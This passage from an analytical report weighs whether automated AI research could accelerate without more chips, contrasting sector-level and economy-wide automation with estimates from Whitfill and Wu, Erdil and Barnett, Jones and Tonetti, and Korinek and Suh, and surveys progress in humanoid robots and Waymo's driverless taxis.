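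On that reading, researchers can substitute for computing power, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above 1. But the models grew too, and an experiment that was large enough to be informative in 2016 may have been far too small by 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting experiments near the size of the latest models instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies hardly switched from experiments to researchers. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

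If the elasticity is above 1, automated researchers at a company with a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating progress as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, they can do this only if improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off explosive progress without AI.

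Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 yearly observations, and some of the wages are guessed and some of the chips assumed. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly data on research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing power. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which means that only changes in headcount can show how companies responded to the price of those experiments. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

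Epoch AI's Erdil and Barnett take the elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing as a rough guide to AI research. The constant-elasticity function from the previous section shows what this would mean. Suppose experimental compute stays fixed while the supply of researchers, human or automated, grows. The result depends on the weight given to computing power:

| Growth in researchers | Research effort if computing power has half the weight | Research effort if it has one fifth |
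|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 15 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 times | 28 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 43 times |

These limits apply to research effort at any one time. Erdil and Barnett separately claim that a loop running on software alone would fizzle out before it had made AI ten times as efficient. Even if they are right, research could speed up for a while first. A company whose research effort had risen fivefold could do several years' work in one before ideas became much harder to find, and that might matter a great deal even if research sped up no further.

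Erdil and Barnett infer from other industries that a software-only acceleration is unlikely, but they admit that their evidence is weak and that no good estimate exists for AI research. Nobody knows whether factories are a good guide. In many factories, a worker without a machine makes almost nothing, while a researcher without a large cluster can still analyse old results, prove a theorem or run a smaller test.

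### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results carry over to larger scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important results of the past decade carried over badly. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of the gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period.

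Most of the innovations tested made training less than twice as efficient, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but training a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as training one with none. Adding published estimates for improvements outside the experiments still left the total gain for small models under 100-fold.

The rest of the gain seems to have depended on size. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. The extrapolated advantage is roughly 350 times at the computing power used for a typical notable model of 2023, which was far less than the largest models used. Chinchilla scaling,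 a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data, adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

If this is right, much of what looks like progress in algorithms came from using the same few algorithms with more computing power. A company whose computing power stopped growing would stop making that kind of progress, however many automated researchers it had. It might also overlook an idea as important as the transformer, because in a small test such an idea could appear to make little difference, or even to worsen performance.

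The evidence involves a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and a typical notable model of 2023 used around a hundred thousand times as much computing power as that transformer. Gundlach and colleagues could explain only a 3,360-fold gain out of the 22,000-fold total. Their study also stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. Ho and colleagues searched their data on historical models for algorithms whose advantage grows with scale and found little sign of them, although they were fitting a trend to published results and ran no experiments.

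Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but they question whether it had to. They give an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency beyond the level of computing power adds nothing. With 10 units of computing power, better algorithms could raise capability from 10 to at most 100. But companies may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because those were the runs they were planning. If chips were scarce, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work better in small training runs, as university laboratories already do, though nobody has tested how much they would find.

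### The case that software is enough

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) make the best-known argument that AI progress could accelerate without more chips. They assume that AI research is already fully automated. More efficient algorithms then let the same chips run more automated researchers, who improve the algorithms further. If doubling the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency, the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates.

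Eth and Davidson conclude from the history of AI software that automated research could well speed itself up. In Tadepalli's comparison, their estimate is that each doubling of research yields 1 to 4 doublings in efficiency. Other central estimates there run from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models. Most are above 1, but nearly all have ranges that extend below 1. They also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured return came from the extra chips and would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

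Eth and Davidson consider two objections: training a new model from scratch takes months, and many improvements require experiments that use a lot of computing power. They think there are ways around both. Better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for training runs and experiments, so a company could do more of them each year with the same chips. AI systems can also improve without being retrained from scratch, for example through better software around an existing model.

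Whether cheaper experiments solve the problem depends on which experiments the research requires. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let a company run ten times as many tests on models of last year's ability for the same money. But the company will also use the gain to train a more capable model. If tests are informative only on models close to the new one in size, each test will cost as much as before. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ mainly for this reason, and Gundlach and colleagues' results give some support to the second.

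*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) extends the argument from one loop to a network of them. It finds that several loops can together sustain an acceleration when none is strong enough alone, a result that Cunningham and colleagues use. For example, a company's research might improve both how it trains its models and how efficiently they run. Running models more efficiently provides more agent-hours for research on training, and better-trained models find further ways to run efficiently. The two companies in the earlier example reach 1.1 in the same way.

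In one of these loops, a more capable model brings in more revenue or investment, which pays for more chips, which help produce a better model. This already happens at the level of a single company. It requires no robots or change in the wider economy, because the company can outbid others for chips, though someone still has to make them. Loops through national income are part of the comparison between one sector and the whole economy.

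### Chips, power and permits

All these models hold the supply of chips fixed for simplicity, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. In the constant-elasticity calculation, unlimited researchers could raise research effort at most fivefold, and tripling experimental compute would raise that limit to fifteenfold. Research effort that had reached the limit would therefore keep growing, but only as fast as the supply of chips.

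Software alone cannot speed up the supply of computing power. Agents might design a better chip, but a factory has to make it, and expanding production takes buildings, specialised machines and trained technicians. The chips go into data centres, which need electricity, cooling equipment and connections to the grid. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI could accelerate this work only if firms used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply the chipmakers too. Much of the work is physical, so robots able to do it would remove part of the limit.

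One company can get round a shortage for a while by buying chips that would have gone to others, or by moving its own chips from serving customers to research. The industry as a whole can do only the second. Inference Magazine guessed that companies used about 60 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 10 per cent for experiments. If those proportions were right, a company that stopped serving customers could make a one-time sevenfold increase in its computing power for experiments, but would lose the revenue that pays for new chips.

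Data centres also need land and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion of projects over three years. Automated researchers could help developers prepare applications, but residents, courts and local councils would still decide at their own pace.

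## How automating one sector differs from automating the whole economy

AI research is a small sector that depends on many others for its chips, buildings and electricity. Fully automating the economy would include automating AI research, but AI could run its own research while people still did much of the other work. Automating AI research also differs from automating the whole economy in how varied the tasks are, how many organisations have to take part, whether tasks that are hard to automate can be dropped, and what the output can be used for.

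### Four differences

Epoch AI's list of tasks in AI research has a little over sixty entries, nearly all of them done at a computer. The O\*NET database, which covers the American economy, has about 1,000 jobs, each with its own task list. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused dementia patient at night. A short list isn't always easy to automate, though, because full automation requires automating even the hardest task, and deciding what a laboratory should try next may be harder for AI than most office work.

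Automating frontier AI research requires only a few companies to adopt AI, and those companies build it themselves. They can give their researchers a new agent on the day it works. A hospital that wants the same agent has to buy it, connect it to patient records, retrain staff and satisfy its insurer and regulator, and every other hospital has to repeat the process. One company is enough to automate AI research at the frontier, while automating the whole economy depends on adoption by millions of separate employers.

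AI companies can often avoid an awkward task because they care about the result, not how they get it. They can stop writing internal memos, favour research questions whose answers can be scored, or replace a good researcher's hunches with a thousand cheap experiments. A nursing home can't avoid night care by admitting only patients who sleep through the night. But AI companies can't drop every task that is hard to automate, since a person or a machine still has to judge whether a result is true. Other industries can sometimes redesign their work too. Jones and Tonetti describe how farmers have always had to till the soil, but went from doing it by hand to using an ox and plough, and now use a satellite-guided tractor.

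The last difference is that AI research has a direct feedback loop, because better AI can help design the AI that replaces it. A better oven helps a bakery make more bread, but the bread doesn't help anyone design the next oven. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, progress has become harder as technology has advanced, so steady improvement has required more and more research effort. In AI research, the product itself can supply some of that effort. The economy as a whole also has a feedback loop, in which higher output pays for new machines and more research, but it is slower because it works through investment and construction.

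### Narrow and broad capabilities

The extra loop in AI research needs only narrow capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues show this by replacing the single measure of capability in their model with two: C₁, which helps to find better algorithms, and C₂, which helps to produce goods and services. Better algorithms raise both, but only C₁ feeds back into research, so in the model, whether algorithms keep accelerating doesn't depend on C₂.

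Whether C₂ accelerates too depends on how much of each gain in algorithmic efficiency carries over into broad abilities, and on whether that proportion is changing. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and makes AI 10 per cent more useful to ordinary businesses. The next doubling takes eight months and adds 5 per cent, and the one after that takes a little over five months and adds 2.5 per cent. The algorithms improve faster each time, but the yearly gain to businesses falls from 10 per cent to 7.5 and then to about 5.6. Cunningham and colleagues call this change in the carry-over a *superelasticity*, meaning the elasticity of an elasticity, and in this example it is negative.

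They think this could happen if larger training runs were enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of data held it back in other practical work. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. It is easy to measure whether a program runs faster, so an AI system can practise on millions of examples. There is no comparable record of how a good site manager deals with late deliveries and angry electricians.

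The two kinds of capability overlap in practice. Cunningham and colleagues admit that their clean division is a strong simplification. They say an acceleration in "narrow" abilities would probably include everything that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. That would affect the real economy, but very unevenly, and some of the gains might spread to tasks that are harder to check.

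The overlap between the skills needed for AI research and for other work matters most for full automation. Research gets faster as AI gets better at optimising code, but it will still need people until AI can also choose the problems and judge the results. If those tasks require the same broad judgement as management or policy work, narrow capabilities will accelerate AI research without fully automating it. Cunningham and colleagues describe what a narrow acceleration would look like, but do not measure how likely it is.

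### What a small sector adds directly

Suppose AI research makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy and automation makes it ten times as productive. If nobody wanted any more research than before, nine tenths of the people and equipment in the sector would be free to do something else. That would be worth 0.09 per cent of the economy's output. If companies instead bought more research as it became cheaper, so that its share of spending stayed the same, the gain would be the share multiplied by the natural logarithm of the productivity increase:

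0.001 × ln(10) ≈ 0.0023, or about 0.2 per cent

A tenfold gain in AI research would directly add about as much to total output as an economy growing at 2 per cent a year adds in six weeks. If automated AI research has a large effect on total output, almost all of it must come from what better AI does in other sectors. Suppose the resulting models make office work and other mental work 1 per cent more productive. If such work accounts for a third of the economy, output rises by about 0.3 per cent, more than the direct effect of the tenfold gain in research.

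Automated AI research can be important even if its direct effect on the economy is small. But growth statistics could remain almost unchanged for some time after a company automates its research.

Even much larger sectors add surprisingly little if the rest of the economy stays as it was. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks while nothing else changed. If *s* is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then

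new output / old output = [1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula applies only when σ is below 1. It gives the following gains:

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 2% of GDP (roughly the share of software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| One third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% |
| 95% of GDP | 111% | 261% | 1,900% |

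Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, accounts for one third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity in March 2026, 0.3, infinite productivity in all that work would make the country only about a fifth richer. The gain is limited because people would still have to drive the lorries, lay the bricks and care for the sick, and the formula assumes that automated cognitive work would never lead to machines that help them.

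Assumptions that look quite different can produce the same estimated gain. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports a gain of 19 per cent from replacing all cognitive labour, but assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs. The table gives 19 per cent for half of GDP when the elasticity is 0.2. With the March elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be 35 per cent.

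Jones often says that infinite software would make the country just 2 per cent richer, the same as software's share of GDP. That figure is exact only when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. At the lower values that he and Tonetti use, the gain is below 1 per cent.

### Growth when some links stay weak

The formula leaves out new ideas, which are the main reason to expect AI to speed up growth. Jones and Tonetti therefore built a second model, in which machines gradually take over tasks, higher output pays for more research, and research improves machines, which leads to more automation. They fitted the model to American data since 1950 and used it to simulate future years.

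In the version that continues historical patterns, growth accelerates for decades, but very slowly. In the newest results, from a talk in May 2026, Jones shows income per person about 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040 and 15 per cent above it by 2060. His chart doesn't print those dates beside the points, but the growth rates he gives imply them. The March paper gave 13 per cent for 2060, and its chart has a point at 3 per cent that fits 2040. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated 4 per cent for 2040 and 19 per cent for 2060, and warned that the numbers would change. The 2040 estimate has barely changed since then, but the 2060 estimate depends noticeably on how they fit the model.

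The other version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. In the May results, annual growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, and income per person is by then 3.2 times what it would have been on its old trend. In the March paper, income in this version becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. "Infinite" means that the equations stop making sense, because machines do everything and make more machines. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture.

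They also vary what happens to the tasks that are hardest to automate. In one case machines eventually do every task, in another people always keep about 3 per cent of tasks, and in a third the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow version, the three futures look the same for about 75 years. The last few tasks don't yet matter much, for the same reason that the last 1 per cent of research work matters little while agents are only ten times as fast as people. In the fast version, the three futures diverge within about 40 years of the simulation's start in 2020.

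A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, yet the American economy has kept growing at roughly 2 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti explain this by arguing that growth came from handing more tasks to machines, and much less from improving machines at the tasks they already did. They estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in productivity since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks.

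The data on automation are weaker. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction had been automated in different years, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but this minimum falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation in private business was half of ChatGPT's estimate.

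Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what general-purpose AI can do. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, assuming that robots will match a typical worker at general labour around the end of this decade. Weak links would remain, but they would be things like energy supply instead of human labour. The criticism of the data is fair, but the growth forecast depends heavily on the assumption about robots.

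The model is also of limited use for judging which automation comes first, because Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mixture of goods and labour as everything else. One process therefore automates both production and research, so AI research can't be fully automated before the rest of the economy. The model shows how slowly an economy changes when research and production advance together, but not what would happen if one kind of research were automated far earlier than everything else.

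### Whether the difficult tasks ever run out

Whether the long tail ends is an assumption in Jones and Tonetti's work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, connect it to how complex human work is. They divide work into tiny "atomistic" tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. The ranking differs from human intuition, because multiplying two large numbers takes a machine almost no computation, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a lot.

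At any time there is a frontier of complexity. Machines or people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it. The frontier rises exponentially as computing power improves. What happens in the end depends on the shape of the distribution of tasks:

- If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the distribution is *bounded*. The frontier passes the last task on some definite date, automation is complete, and wages collapse to what a machine doing the same work would earn.
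- If there is no maximum, the distribution is *unbounded*, and there are always some tasks that only people can do. When its tail is thick enough, meaning that many very complex tasks remain, people always have enough work and wages can rise for ever. When the tail is thin, wages eventually collapse even though some human tasks remain.

Wages can collapse before full automation because people who lose one kind of work compete for what is left. Suppose every task has to be done in equal amounts, and an economy's machines can do three times as much work as its people, so people supply a quarter of total capacity. While more than a quarter of tasks require people, labour is scarce and employers compete for it. Once fewer than a quarter of tasks require people, some people have to take tasks that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than the machine costs. In general, the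 threshold is the human share of total capacity, L/(K + L), where L is labour and K is machinery measured in the same units.

Building more machines lowers this threshold. With nine times as much machine capacity as human capacity, labour stays scarce until fewer than a tenth of the tasks need people. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation, which reduces the number of tasks that need people, and the accumulation of capital, which makes people more valuable at the tasks that remain.

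Their simulations cover four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each period, and output and wages grow for ever at about the pace of the past century. Two others assume that task complexity has an upper limit, so every task is eventually automated, after 20 years in one scenario and 5 in the other. That range comes from a 2023 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Output then grows up to ten times as fast, while wages collapse as the last human tasks are automated. In the fourth, AI suddenly automates a large share of work, perhaps most cognitive jobs, but leaves a long tail of tasks for humans. Wages fall sharply, then recover once enough new machinery has been built to make labour scarce again.

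Korinek and Suh argue that the distribution is bounded because the human brain has finite computing capacity, so no task that people do can require an unlimited amount. This is a good reason to think full automation is possible in principle, but it does not show when it will happen. In their basic model, they also focus on cognitive tasks and assume that the frontier rises at a steady rate whatever happens in the economy.

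Society may reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation became technically possible. Scarce minerals or other resources in fixed supply would instead slow growth and worsen the outlook for wages.

Korinek and Suh model a whole economy, but their distinction between bounded and long-tailed sets of tasks also applies to a single sector. AI research could have a bounded set of tasks while the rest of the economy had a long, thick tail. AI companies would then stop needing researchers at some definite point, and the displaced researchers could take other work. Their pay might fall without wages falling generally. General wages would collapse only if machines also took over nearly everything else those people could do.

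### Where the economic value lies

Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI think most of the value of AI will come from automating ordinary work, because research of every kind contributes less to growth than people suppose. They cite official American figures for 1988 to 2022, when labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Research funded by private companies accounted for 0.2 percentage points of this. They credit publicly funded research with another 0.2 points, since it is much smaller but its benefits spread more widely. Together, the two account for about 20 per cent of productivity growth.

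About half of the growth came from workers having more buildings, machines and other capital. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that anyone who wants to create the most economic value should automate whatever costs the most now, which is ordinary labour.

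The labour elasticity is estimated at 0.6, roughly five times the elasticity for research. With these elasticities, doubling the country's effective workforce would raise output by about 52 per cent, while doubling its research would raise output by about 9 per cent.

However, doubling the workforce takes far more AI workers than doubling the number of researchers. If doubling labour has five times the effect of doubling research but costs 20 times as much, each dollar spent on research adds about four times as much to output as a dollar spent on ordinary labour. A country with a limited number of AI workers would therefore gain more, at first, by putting them into research. The comparison is rough, because research also needs laboratories and equipment. Erdil and Barnett also point out that most of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company that pays for it. A company that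 sells AI therefore has good reason to sell it for ordinary work, even if research would be worth more to society.

They consider the objection that the statistics understate the value of research. Even if research causes all the productivity growth that extra capital and labour don't explain, an assumption they call unsupported, they find that a 1 per cent increase in research raises output by only about 0.3 per cent, half the effect of the same increase in labour. They accept that a technology that could automate all research, and was used only for that, would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they dispute that this would be its most valuable use.

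A more serious difficulty is that past research is a poor guide to research done by AI on AI. The statistics cover a period when people did the research, and results such as a new drug or a better engine did not add to the number of researchers. A better AI model, by contrast, increases the amount and quality of research that the same chips can do. The figures also come from decades in which research effort grew gradually, so we can't tell from them what would happen if it grew a hundredfold in a few years.

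Erdil and Barnett answer that a shortage of experimental compute would soon stop the loop. Their argument about AI research therefore depends more on the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers than on 34 years of American productivity data. The data are still useful for judging what happens after the research, because they suggest that even excellent new ideas raise output slowly until companies invest in using them.

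### How income pays for computing power

Automating AI research and automating the rest of the economy can each speed up the other, because revenue from broad use of AI pays for the chips behind the next model, and a better model is useful to more customers. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their economic model by letting output fund computing power. The same equations apply whether "output" means one AI company's revenue or a country's GDP.

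Algorithmic progress then sustains its own acceleration if three effects add up to more than 1. The first is the loop inside research. In the second, income from better AI pays for larger training runs and more data. In the third, income from better algorithms pays for more research computing power.

Earlier estimates give an idea of how strong the income effects would have to be. The research loop came to about 0.56 if Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold uplift. Let *x* be the percentage by which a company's income rises when it trains its model with 1 per cent more computing power, and suppose that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency helps just as much. The second effect is then *x*, leaving aside data. The third is *x* multiplied by the return to research, which is about 1, and by 0.45, the exponent on computing power in Greenblatt's formula. The condition becomes

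0.56 + x + 0.45x > 1

This holds when *x* is above about 0.3, which means that doubling the computing power behind a company's model raises its income by more than about 23 per cent. If the staff's uplift has the smaller effect on research that Greenblatt's formula implies, the research loop is only about 0.3 and *x* has to exceed 0.48, so each doubling has to raise income by more than about 40 per cent.

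Nobody has published a good estimate of *x*. Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities that researchers would need to measure to apply their full condition. The calculation also assumes that spending on chips rises in proportion to income and that chips don't become more expensive. One company can buy more chips without raising the price much, but if every AI company tries to buy more at once, the price will rise until factories catch up with demand.

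The income loop reconnects narrow and broad capabilities. If AI improved only at optimising its own algorithms, customers would have little reason to pay more for it, so *x* would be close to zero and only the research loop would remain. Investors might cover the cost for a while in the hope of later sales, but in the long run the money for chips has to come from people and businesses that find AI useful.

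AI companies can increase their income without waiting for the whole economy to grow. If a law firm spends less on junior staff and more on AI, the AI company's revenue rises even if the law firm produces no more. Growth in national income can also fund AI, but more slowly. If incomes are only 4 per cent above trend by 2040, as in the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two versions, the extra output will pay for few additional chips.

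In the loop within a company, revenue mostly lets the company outbid others for existing chips. The national loop can increase the supply of chips once automation reaches chip factories, power stations and construction sites. Erdil and Barnett expect growth to accelerate mainly in this way, as a larger economy reinvests its output in capital and becomes more productive with experience of using it.

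Using AI across many sectors also produces training data. An agent that handles insurance claims encounters forged receipts, missing forms and customers who change their story, and its mistakes become data that an AI laboratory could not easily invent. This could ease a data shortage that might otherwise keep AI's progress narrow.

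## How far robots and ordinary businesses have come

At the end of 2026, general-purpose robots do a few repetitive jobs in factories, mostly in trials. Driverless taxis carry passengers in parts of 15 American cities, and remote staff help when the cars can't handle a situation. About a fifth of American firms use AI at all. Both general robotics and the use of AI throughout the economy are far from complete. Robots still lack skill and reliability, and many businesses have yet to use what AI can already do.

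### Why physical skills are hard to automate

Language models learned mainly from existing text written by people. No similar collection exists for the movements and forces people use to pack a box or tighten a bolt, so robotics companies have to create one. Usually a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task by remote control, and a model learns to imitate the recordings. Recording can go no faster than the person works. If folding a shirt takes two minutes, 100,000 examples take more than 3,300 hours to record, and the robot learns mostly about shirts. The American robot maker Apptronik plans to combine robot recordings, video from a human point of view and artificial data at a site it calls Robot Park, according to Freedom Bunker's *BTIG Spots “Real-World Evidence” Humanoid Robots Are Entering The Workforce* (2026), which relays a note from analysts at the investment bank BTIG.

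Developers also train robots in simulation, where a robot can get years of practice in a few days. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, says accurate simulated physics has dramatically sped up robot learning. But simulations are less accurate when robots handle objects, because the outcome depends on friction, slipping and how soft things bend. A robot that has practised on a simulated cable may fail with a real one that is slightly stiffer. People still do most of the assembly of wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through a car.

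A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo than a coding agent's. A coding agent can crash a program a thousand times overnight and restart it each time, but a robot that drops a gearbox may break it, and somebody has to clear up before the next attempt. An AI company can also copy a better model to all its computers within hours, whereas a robot maker has to build each robot from motors, gears and batteries.

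Some roboticists think the hardware isn't good enough. Rodney Brooks (2025) argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human dexterity depends on touch, which the hand senses with about 17,000 receptors, and that current training methods largely ignore touch. However, people with numb fingertips can still pick up a full glass, and people with simple hook prostheses farm and weld. Better control may therefore make up for crude hands in many jobs, though probably not the most delicate ones.

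### What robots do outside demonstrations

A video can prove that a robot can physically do a task without proving that it can do it all day, because the developer chooses the task, arranges the room and picks the best attempt. Even so, demonstrations are improving fast. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of handling tasks he judged to be beyond current robots, and within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them.

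Robots have done much worse when outsiders chose the tasks and scored the results. Stanford University's 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge consisted of 50 household tasks in simulation. The winning entry, which Larchenko and colleagues (2025) describe in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. That result is about a year old, and newer systems may do better.

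Manufacturers are making more humanoid robots. Companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives 14,400 for Chinese producers alone. The Chinese company AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026, or 43.1 per cent of the world market. If both of AgiBot's figures are right, the industry shipped about 22,500 in those six months, more than either figure for all of 2025.

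Shipment numbers don't measure how much useful work robots do, since many of the robots go to researchers, schools and tourist attractions. Tesla started producing its Optimus robot in 2026 but is keeping this year's units in-house for testing and data collection. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, calls reliability a central obstacle. The BTIG analysts are optimistic about the industry but say that AI-enabled robots bring in limited revenue today.

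One of the best-documented factory trials of humanoid robots took place at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Over 11 months, robots from Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). They averaged about 72 parts an hour, a respectable pace, but worked only about 26 hours a week. The totals don't include how often staff had to step in, so they don't show whether the robots worked unsupervised.

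Plans for larger deployments also begin with simple tasks. The British company Humanoid expects to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the factories of Schaeffler, a German industrial supplier, by 2032. The first phase, from December 2026 to June 2027, covers box handling at one site and near-full-scale testing at another, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026). Robots have barely begun paid work in homes. 1X has been taking orders for a $20,000 household robot called Neo, and in May it expected to start shipping by the end of the year. People were still building the Neos in May, though 1X's founder hopes that Neos will one day do that work.

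Specialised robots are much further along. Amazon has more than a million in its warehouses, and factories around the world use millions of mechanical arms. These machines repeat a small number of movements in places that engineers have arranged for them, and the engineering often costs several times as much as the arm. They are evidence that firms will automate physical work when it is profitable, but general robotics requires machines that can work in places that haven't been arranged for them.

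### How reliable a robot has to be

Some of the companies that spoke to BTIG's analysts said their systems now complete particular tasks with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Whether that is good enough depends on how many things have to go right in a row. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*:

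| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Clearing a table after dinner might take 100 steps, counting each grasp, lift and placement. A robot that gets 99 per cent of them right would finish without a mistake about once in three attempts. To do so 99 times in 100, it would have to make a hundred times fewer errors. A short video would hardly show the difference, because even the first robot gets through ten steps without a mistake nine times out of ten.

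The calculation underestimates how often a robot will succeed if it can recover from mistakes. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99 per cent of steps, notices nine out of ten of its failures and tries those steps once more. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent, roughly what it would be if the robot made a tenth as many errors. But retrying only works when the robot can undo the mistake, so it would help after dropping a spoon but not after breaking a glass.

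Factories can also tolerate more failures than homes, because staff are nearby. A robot that moves a box every minute with 99 per cent reliability fails about five times in an eight-hour shift. If each failure takes someone five minutes to fix, one attendant can look after about 20 robots. In an empty flat, the same robot might leave a box blocking the door until its owner came home. Robots can therefore be profitable in factories long before they are ready for unsupervised work elsewhere.

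### Driverless taxis

Driving is the best-measured example of a physical job with a long tail of rare situations. Cars can follow lanes and stop at lights on most trips, but over millions of miles they also encounter burst pipes, funeral processions and police officers waving them through red lights. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla for five years, describes a long gap between demonstration and product in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck on roads in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy took a faultless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars and thought the technology was nearly finished.

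Dmitri Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive, recalls in an interview with the investment firm a16z that Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 with about a dozen people from earlier driverless-car competitions, including him. The project later became the company Waymo. In October 2015 a blind man took what Waymo (2020) calls the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, five years after that ride and 11 years after the project began. Dolgov thinks a working demonstration is at best 1 per cent of the work, according to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*.

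Growth has been much faster since then. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). By October 2026 it operated in 15 American cities and had 15 more "up next" (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It covers only part of each city, but within a week in October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The fleets are still small. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and about 100 in Dallas (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

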